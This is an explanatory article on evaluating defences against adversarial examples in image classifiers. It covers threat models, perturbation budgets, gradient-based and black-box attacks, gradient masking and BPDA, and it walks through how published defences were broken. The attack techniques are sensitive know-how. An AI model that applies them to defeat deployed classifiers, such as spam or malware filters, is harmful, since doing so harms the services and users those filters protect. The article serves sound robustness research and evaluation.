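# How to evaluate and compare defences against adversarial examples

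## What does a defence's accuracy under attack measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it wrongly. This matters wherever someone gains from a model's mistakes, as with spam filters and malware scanners. Researchers first described the weakness in neural networks in 2013, and others have since proposed hundreds of defences, which are meant to make such alterations harmless by changing the model, its training or how its inputs are handled.

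These defences have proved very difficult to evaluate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that the evaluations of most defences are soon found to be incorrect or incomplete. The disputed figure is nearly always accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them.

### Classifiers, norms and budgets

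A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and picks one of K classes. A neural network first computes one score per class, the logits z(1), …, z(K). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp z(i) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

The network predicts the class with the highest score. A loss L(x, y) measures how badly its output for input x fits the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives the correct class. It is close to zero when p(y) is close to one and grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large. Both rely on the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how a tiny change in each weight or pixel affects the loss.

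If δ is the alteration, the model receives x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σᵢ δᵢ²). The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed, and it should be small enough that the true label stays the same. An adversarial example is a valid input x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that the model misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one particular wrong label.

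Three image datasets dominate the literature. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is far larger, with 1,281,167 training images. Evaluations on MNIST customarily use the same budget as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). For the other two datasets, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed budgets for a public leaderboard, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

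| Dataset | Images | Held out for testing | Customary budget, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale digits, 28×28 pixels, 10 classes | 10,000 | L-infinity 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour, 32×32 pixels, 10 classes | 10,000 | L-infinity 8/255, or L2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Colour photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 (validation set) | L-infinity 4/255 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Under the L-infinity budget, an attacker may change each value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Under the L2 budget, the attacker may change a single value by up to half its range, or all of them by up to about 2.3 steps each. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so scores measured under the two are not comparable.

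### Robust accuracy

For a classifier f and n test inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the quantity that everybody would like to know is

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum means that an image counts only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted alteration; one bad δ is enough to lose it. The sum then averages over the test set. With ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

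Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines as the share of initially correct inputs on which the attack succeeds. Robust accuracy, by contrast, is a share of the whole test set. If an attack reduces a model's accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, its success rate is 41.5/87.3, or 47.5%.

A few hundred random samples are enough to estimate how a model copes with random noise on average, but random sampling does not find the worst point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that calculating the worst case exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Evaluators therefore run an attack and use the worst alteration it finds in place of the true worst case.

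### Three attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within the L-infinity budget could raise it more. The method needs only one gradient, yet it made one early network misclassify 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Its inventors wanted to show how close to linear such networks are. Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test of a defence.

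Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls the result back inside the budget and the valid range of pixel values. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful evaluator restarts it several times and keeps any adversarial example it finds. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to other norms by replacing the sign with the steepest direction that the norm allows.

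Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD because, when they restarted it from 100,000 random points for individual test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence covered only the networks they examined, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later traced failures of PGD on other networks to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

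The third attack turns the problem round. Where PGD fixes the budget and raises the loss, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest alteration that works. In the L2 version, for a target class t, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), with g = max( max{z(i) : i ≠ t} − z(t), −κ )

The first term keeps the alteration small. The second is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the target, and κ sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the others (normally κ = 0). The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the search fails to change the label, and if it is too large, the search finds a larger alteration than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search for c, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each round. They also compared seven versions of g. Cross-entropy,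 until then the most common suggestion, performed worst, and the best version found alterations about a third the size.

For each image, this attack returns the size of the smallest successful alteration. An evaluator can then calculate the accuracy at any budget ε by counting the images for which this size is larger than ε. All three attacks use the model's gradients, so they require knowledge of its weights, while other attacks need only its outputs.

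### Kinds of defence

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a game between two players, where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the data:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

To approximate the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights. The trainer then updates the weights on the altered images to reduce the outer minimum's objective, and repeats both steps. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network in that study to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* found that by July 2026 the newest robust models had come closer to ordinary ones, but a substantial gap remained. Adversarial training is nonetheless the usual baseline, and the most robust models in Croce and Hein's comparison of more than 50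 were variations on it.

Preprocessing defences leave the classifier f unchanged and apply a transformation g to its input, so the system computes f(g(x)). The transformation might remove noise or reduce the number of colours. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that many such defences keep g(x) close to x, since the classifier must still recognise the image. In one variant, purification, a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, tries to remove the perturbation.

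A detector may refuse to classify an input. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed an early one. The attacker then has to cause a wrong label and also avoid rejection. The defender has to limit how many ordinary inputs the detector rejects, and the score depends on how one counts those rejections.

Certified methods prove, for a given input, that no alteration up to a stated size changes the prediction. One method, interval bound propagation, passes the whole range of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer and checks that the correct class always scores highest. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and derives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeds. Carlini and colleagues caution that such proofs cover only the inputs tested, and when they wrote,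 the best uncertified defences appeared far more robust than any certified one.

Gradient masking is an effect of some defences rather than a type of defence, so it does not belong in this list. A model's gradients are masked when they do not help an attacker find adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. A preprocessing step with no usable gradient can cause this, and so can adversarial training done badly. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to resist the one-step attack but had no robustness to PGD. Masking raises a model's accuracy under gradient-based attacks without making the model more robust. A certificate avoids this problem because it does not depend on an attack failing.

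### Why the score is an upper bound

Suppose an attack A returns, for each image x, one altered image A(x) within the budget. If the classifier gets A(x) wrong, the image is not robust, and the matter is settled. If the classifier gets A(x) right, the evaluator has learned about a single point out of all those the budget allows. Since the minimum over all permitted alterations cannot be larger than the value at one of them,

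robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack A

and this holds for every attack, good or bad. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry: whoever breaks a defence needs one method that works, while the defender must show that no method can.

Defensive distillation, the textbook example, trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images. The defended network still had adversarial examples, and the 0.5% rate showed only that the older attacks were too weak to find most of them.

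Stronger attacks also lower the measured accuracy of a sound defence, though less dramatically. Mądry and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with three attacks. It kept 56.1% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, the accuracy of a single network fell from 95.6% under the one-step method to 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Each figure is an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and the lowest bound is the most informative. The figure to quote for the CIFAR-10 network is therefore 45.8%, though its robust accuracy may be lower.

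A reported robust accuracy of 60% means that attacks succeed on some images, so one more adversarial example does not contradict it, as Jung and Szyller observe. To refute it, an attacker must reduce accuracy on the test images below 60% while staying within the same budget. A single counterexample inside the certified radius, however, disproves a certificate.

### Several attacks at once

An evaluator who runs more than one attack has to combine the results image by image. Suppose a model classifies all 100 test images correctly before any attack, and two attacks each break 40 of them, including 20 that both break. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, so the average is also 60%. But together the attacks break 40 + 40 − 20 = 60 images, which leaves 40. The correct figure is therefore 40%, because a real attacker can try both attacks on every image and needs only one to work.

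Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, follows this rule. One of the CIFAR-10 defences they tested, by Xiao and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 79.28% and a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. One of the four attacks broke no images, so accuracy stayed at 79.28%. The other three lowered it to 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%, and only 18.50% of images survived all four. Combining the attacks mattered far less on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the best single attack left 44.28% and all four together left 44.04%. The rule takes no extra work to apply, and it protects against cases where attacks succeed on different images. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also applies it to networks that label every pixel of an image, taking the most damaging of three attacks on each image, and warns that the result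 may still be too optimistic.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy alongside the AutoAttack score. The gap between the bounds shows how much remains unknown. In Croce and Hein's study, one MNIST network trained with certification in mind had a proven lower bound of 93.32% and kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) found a much wider gap for a text classifier with ordinary training. Its accuracy was about 50% under attack and its certified accuracy was 0%, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere in between.

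Even an exact value would be an average over inputs, so it would not measure how easily the most fragile inputs can be attacked. To study those inputs, Jung and Szyller gave a wrong label to training images close to a decision boundary and trained the network on the full training set, including these planted images. They then searched for small changes to the planted images that would make the network predict the original label. With 1% of the training set relabelled, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had learned to mislabel, while a conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. Some of that gap comes from the set-up, since the planted images began near a boundary and the attack pushed them back towards their true class. Robust accuracy on the ordinary test set remained largely unchanged.

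## What must be fixed before two defences can be compared?

Robust accuracy is the minimum accuracy over everything the attacker may do, so it is undefined until a threat model specifies what that includes. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and point out that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attack that fools the network with changes the threat model excludes may be useful research, but it does not refute the claim.

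### Goal and starting point

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it must produce a chosen wrong label rather than any wrong label, so the same network looks stronger against targeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are very similar, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman means little. They add that defenders should argue for robustness to untargeted attacks, which is more demanding. In some applications, only one kind of error matters. For a malware scanner, for example, the only error of interest may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

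In nearly all defence papers, the attacker starts from a random test image and alters it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many real attackers choose their own starting point. For example, a spammer who sends advertisements as pictures composes each picture from scratch. Such an attacker can look for the starting point where the defence is weakest, so an average over random test images overstates how well the defence protects against them.

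### What the attacker knows

Papers use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" in conflicting ways, so Athalye and colleagues prefer a list of what the attacker may or may not have:

- the model's architecture and its weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- the randomness used at test time, either the actual values or only their distribution
- if the weights are secret, the right to query the model, and what a query returns

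Carlini and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and if queries cannot extract it. Fresh random numbers for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

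A randomised model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the evaluator has to say how many wrong answers make a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, within a perturbation budget of 8/255. The defence's accuracy was 0% by their usual count and below 10% when they required ten wrong answers out of ten. The difference is small here, but two papers with different rules would have reported different accuracies for the same attack.

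In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) adopted three levels of attacker knowledge from earlier security research. A *zero-knowledge* attacker does not know that a defence exists and attacks the unprotected model. A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows the type of defence and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data. A *perfect-knowledge* attacker knows the parameters too.

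One defence Carlini and Wagner studied, by Grosse and colleagues, trains the classifier to put adversarial examples in an extra class. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the examples from a zero-knowledge attacker. A perfect-knowledge attacker succeeded on every image, and the average L2 length of the alterations had to grow only from 2.05 to 2.26. For the limited-knowledge case, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one protected model on each half, attacked the first and tried the resulting adversarial examples on the second. This worked 98% of the time, with alterations 4% larger than the same procedure needed against unprotected models. The same defence can therefore look nearly perfect or nearly worthless, depending on how much the threat model assumes the attacker knows.

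Gilmer and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of who moves first. Any attack procedure that ignores the defence produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and a defender who has seen samples from it can learn to recognise them. The defender loses this advantage when the attacker moves second. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study the zero-knowledge attacker except to show that a defence fails even against that attacker. According to the same paper, Carlini and Wagner regret not making this clear in their detection study.

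### Kinds of black-box access

An attacker without the weights cannot compute gradients directly. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts the alternative attacks by the information they use, and *BlackboxBench* (2023), a later collection of such attacks, groups them the same way.

*Transfer* attacks don't require the target model's outputs. The attacker trains a substitute model, usually on similar data, makes adversarial examples for it and tries them on the target, since many of them also fool other models. Success depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target.

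*Score-based* attacks read the probabilities or logits that the model returns and use them to estimate the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add random noise uᵢ to the image and subtract it again, and compare the two answers:

∇P(y|x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [ P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ) ]

Here P(y|x) is the probability of class y, n is the number of noise patterns, and σ sets their size. A direction gets a positive weight if it raises the probability and a negative weight if it lowers it. Each gradient takes 2n queries to estimate, and the attacker then uses it in ordinary PGD.

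*Decision-based* attacks use only the model's final label. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies, such as random noise. It takes small random steps that bring the image closer to the original, and keeps a step only if the label stays wrong. After many thousands of steps, the image lies just across the decision boundary and close to the original. On VGG-19, an ImageNet network, the attack's median alteration was smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack.

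What the model returns affects mainly the price of an attack. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one ImageNet classifier under three conditions, always with a randomly chosen target class and an L-infinity budget of 0.05:

| What a query returns | Attack success | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label with its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
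| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

"Robust to black-box attacks" could refer to any row of this table, or to transfer attacks that make no queries. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023) classifies attacks by the queries allowed, the output returned, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data. It found that some papers compared a new attack with older ones under a more restrictive threat model than the older attacks were designed for, which makes the older attacks look weaker than they are.

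### Compute and queries

A white-box attacker has a private copy of the model and can run the attack for as long as it takes. Athalye and colleagues therefore reject artificial limits on computing power, such as a cap below several thousand attack steps. They argue that a defence is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues can think of few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally need between 100 and 1,000 steps to converge, and researchers have found cases that needed a million. With a cap of 100 steps, a defence that only slows the search can therefore appear to remove adversarial examples.

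A defender can limit an attacker's queries, because each one passes through the defender's system. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes the usual way to formalise this limit, which is to set a query budget, the maximum number of queries per input. An attack that has not succeeded within the budget counts as a failure. In a 2018 example from Ilyas and colleagues, the company Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 predictions for its detector of indecent images, after the first 2,500. At that price, 11,550 queries cost less than $30, while 2.7 million queries for a single image cost about $6,500. A service may also limit the rate of queries, and Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban a user at the first forbidden upload. Some detectors look for attacks in the sequence of a user's queries, which makes sense only when the attacker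 has to query the defender's system.

A defender who relies on a query limit still has to check which attacks it stops. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across MNIST digits, which left the digits legible, and tested the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues on the results. It took a median of six queries to find an error. The lines exceed the network's stated perturbation budget, so these errors do not refute its published robustness, but no plausible query limit would have stopped the attack.

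### Why scores under two norms cannot be compared

For an alteration δ of an image with d values, the two common norms obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. The L-infinity budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, allows any change within a box around the image. At a corner of that box, every value has moved by the full amount, and the L2 length of the change is 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the standard L2 budget of 0.5. The fast gradient sign method moves the image to a corner unless a pixel reaches the end of its range. Even a random point inside the box is typically at an L2 distance of about 1.0 from the image. An attacker limited to the L2 budget could move at most 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255.

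Conversely, the L2 budget lets a single value change by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

The inequality also implies that robustness under one norm guarantees little robustness under the other. A network that withstands every L-infinity change of 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand only L2 changes up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the standard L2 budget. A network that withstands every L2 change of 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand only L-infinity changes up to about 2.3/255. Either network may do better in practice, but nobody can infer that from its score. Athalye and colleagues report that training only on L-infinity adversarial examples gives limited robustness under other measures.

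Two L2 figures may not be comparable either, because some papers report the total length of the change and others report a root-mean-square average per value. Athalye and colleagues broke a set of ImageNet defences with a root-mean-square change of 0.05. The L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is a total length, and dividing it by 55.4, the square root of the number of values in an image, gives a root-mean-square equivalent of 0.009. A table that listed 0.05 and 0.5 under "L2" would make the first budget look ten times smaller, when it allows over five times as much change per value.

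### Why scores on two datasets cannot be compared

The usual budget on MNIST is 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10. MNIST allows a larger budget because its digits are bright strokes on a black background. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

Even undefended networks need larger changes on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 before they make an error. Brendel and colleagues measured the median squared change per pixel value that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to cause an error, and found 2.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ on CIFAR-10. The square roots of these figures give a typical change per value about 17 times as large on MNIST.

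A conversion factor would not make results on different datasets comparable, because the datasets also differ in kind. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that looks for unusual weight on the last principal components, the directions in which ordinary images vary least. They found that it worked on MNIST because the border pixels there are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks make them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

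Another detector estimates how close an input lies to training images of the same class, as measured in the network's last hidden layer. It was the most effective defence tested on MNIST but useless on CIFAR-10, where it rated the adversarial example as more typical than the original image 80% of the time. A third detector, which checks whether the network's answer changes when parts of the network are randomly switched off, did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, catching 95% of zero-knowledge attacks compared with 75%.

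The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues are another example, this time without a detector. Their method kept 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. A rival defence that kept 60% on CIFAR-10 would beat their method on the harder task, but a single ranked list would place it below their MNIST result.

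### The dispute over small-norm budgets

So far the argument has taken norm budgets for granted. Gilmer and colleagues do not. They ask what real attackers may send to a model, and arrive at five cases, from the most restricted to the least:

- a change that nobody could notice
- any change that preserves the content, as when someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and crops the picture to escape a copyright filter
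- any input that does not arouse suspicion, such as a disguise that has to pass a guard as well as a camera
- any input that carries a certain payload, such as spam or working malware
- any input at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face

They could not find a convincing real example of the first case, the one closest to a small norm budget. Norms are a poor stand-in for that case anyway, because shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but large in any of these norms. The literature's usual example, a subtly altered stop sign, is also unconvincing because a vandal can knock the sign over instead.

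In their experiment on MNIST, the attacker could change the background freely but not any pixel within two steps of a bright stroke. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell to 0%, though every digit stayed readable. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the network misclassifies one. In Mądry and colleagues' study, adversarial training raised the share of CIFAR-10 images on which this attack succeeds from 4.8% for the ordinary network to 12.7%.

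The paper includes an objection to this last argument from one of its authors, Ian Goodfellow. He argues that an ordinary test set does not reflect deployment either, and that the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. As a rough calculation from the CIFAR-10 figures, if the ordinary network gets everything wrong under attack and the trained one keeps 45.8% accuracy, the trained network makes fewer errors overall once about 15% of inputs are adversarial. Few image classifiers face attacks at that rate, though a spam filter might.

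Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the standard perturbation budget of 8/255 is too large. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network and passed the attacked images to a simple detector that examines spatial frequencies. AutoAttack fooled the network every time, but only 7% of its images both fooled the network and escaped one version of the detector, compared with 55% for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works. AutoAttack was also easier to detect at higher resolution. On ImageNet photographs scaled down to 32×32 pixels, another version of the detector let 11% of its images through, and at 64×64 it let through 4.3%. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to practical applications.

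This experiment gives some evidence about how AutoAttack searches, but it does not show that alterations of up to 8/255 are necessarily detectable. None of the attacks took account of the detector, so the experiment tests only a zero-knowledge attacker, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown how much such results can change when the attacker knows about the defence. The network also had no defence of its own, so changes far below 8/255 would have fooled it, and the attack made larger changes than it needed to. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack easier to detect than the other attacks, but again they did not adapt it to the detector.

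*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, cites this objection as one reason for measuring robustness with the fast gradient sign method and PGD instead of AutoAttack. The other reason is that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models that lacked robust training to below 10%. But a score near zero is correct for these models, and a weaker attack separates them only by how well they resist weak attacks.

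Defenders of norm budgets concede much of the criticism. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues agree that it does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, but they think a model without it will almost certainly fail against them too. If the real attacker can set every pixel, as the pirate with the boxing match can, failure within the budget does imply failure in practice. The inference is weaker if the attacker can only put stickers on a road sign, because many alterations within the budget are then out of reach.

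The norm budget defines exactly which alterations count, so two laboratories can test the same claim. Its critics have not offered an alternative with this practical advantage for comparing defences. Researchers who attack language models usually set no limit on the input, which has made it harder to define a valid attack or compare defences, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. A norm-bounded score can therefore show which of two image classifiers better withstands a specified set of changes, but choosing one to deploy also requires evidence about the changes its attackers would make.

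## Why can a defence look strong when its gradients are useless?

If a model's gradient is zero, random or wrong, PGD makes no useful progress, and the evaluator counts the image as robust. But the model's true robust accuracy does not depend on gradients, so a defence can make them useless, remove no adversarial examples and still score well.

### The first cases

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking". Its simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. The classifier's output stays constant until a different training example becomes the closest, so it has no useful gradient. Yet adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original too.

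Papernot and colleagues bypassed gradient masking in general by training a substitute model. The attacker starts with about 100 images, labels them with the target model and trains the substitute on those labels. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to create new inputs for the target to label, and repeats the cycle. The substitute learns roughly where the target's decision boundaries lie, and its gradients are not masked.

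Papernot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.3, to attack a network trained with one-step adversarial examples of size 0.15. The attack succeeded 10.12% of the time using the network's own gradients and 38.54% of the time using a substitute's, so an attacker with less information succeeded almost four times as often. On a network trained with examples of size 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, which they took as a sign that training on larger perturbations avoids gradient masking. But they used only a one-step attack, and the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on large one-step perturbations had no robustness to PGD.

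Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, is the best-known early example. The defender divides the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax. They set T to a high value, such as 100, when training both networks, and to 1 when using the second.

Because training divides the logits by 100, the second network learns to make them about 100 times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that on MNIST the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Without the division, logits this large push the softmax outputs very close to 0 or 1. The slope of an output p(i) with respect to its own logit is p(i)·(1 − p(i)). With two classes and a gap of 5 between the logits, the larger output is 0.993 and the slope is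 0.0066. With a gap of 500, the slope is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point.

Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the logits by T again before calculating the gradient. This does not change which class has the highest score, so the attacker is still attacking the same classifier. With this and two smaller changes, the success rate of an existing targeted attack rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and the attack altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undefended network, the modified attack succeeded on 86% of images. They say this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

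In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stops the fast gradient sign method. It does when the gradients come from the distilled model itself, but when Papernot and colleagues calculated them on a substitute model, the attack worked at every temperature they tried. Carlini and Wagner later also broke distillation by transferring high-confidence adversarial examples, which lie well past the decision boundary.

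### Seven defences out of nine

By 2018, most researchers proposing new defences tested them with iterative attacks such as PGD, and many defences appeared to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine were the uncertified methods argued to be robust to white-box attacks, including one detector not proposed as a defence in its own right.

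Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Under the threat model of each original paper, the new attacks reduced six of them to between 0% and 9% accuracy when the defences were used without adversarial training. The seventh, a generative purifier tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy.

The other two were adversarial training and a variant of it, and the attacks could not push either below its published accuracy. But a defence that doesn't mask its gradients can still be weak. The variant kept only about 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.015, while Mądry and colleagues' version keeps over 70%.

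Athalye and colleagues call the effect *obfuscated gradients* when it results from how a defence is designed, intentionally or not, rather than from a network learning during training to mislead gradient descent. They distinguish three causes, each of which needs a different fix.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A gradient is *shattered* when it does not exist or is incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step that is not differentiable.

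Suppose a model has a single input between 0 and 1. The defence rounds the input to the nearest 0.1, giving r, and the model outputs class B if r is above 0.55 and class A otherwise. An input of 0.53 rounds to 0.5, so the model outputs A. To change the output to B, the attacker tries to make the score r − 0.55 positive. By the chain rule, the slope of the score with respect to the input is its slope with respect to r, which is 1, times the slope of r with respect to the input, which is 0 because all inputs close to 0.53 round to 0.5. The product is 0, so PGD leaves the input at 0.53 and the defence appears to work.

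With a budget of 0.031, however, the attacker can reach 0.561, which rounds to 0.6, so the model outputs B. Rounding does not make the attacker's task harder, because the label changes at 0.55 with or without it.

BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) fixes the second factor. A neural network's forward pass computes the output from the input, and its backward pass computes the gradient, starting from the loss. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged but, on the backward pass, replaces the unusable step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. In the example, rounding changes the input by at most 0.05, so the attacker can treat it as the identity function, whose slope is 1. The product becomes 1 × 1 = 1, PGD raises the input by the full 0.031, and the real model, rounding included, outputs B.

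In general, if a preprocessing step g keeps g(x) close to x, its derivative is close to that of the identity, so

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker runs the defence on the current image, takes the classifier's gradient at the result and uses it to update the current image. A non-differentiable step in the middle of the network needs its own smooth stand-in. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attacker was then optimising against a different model.

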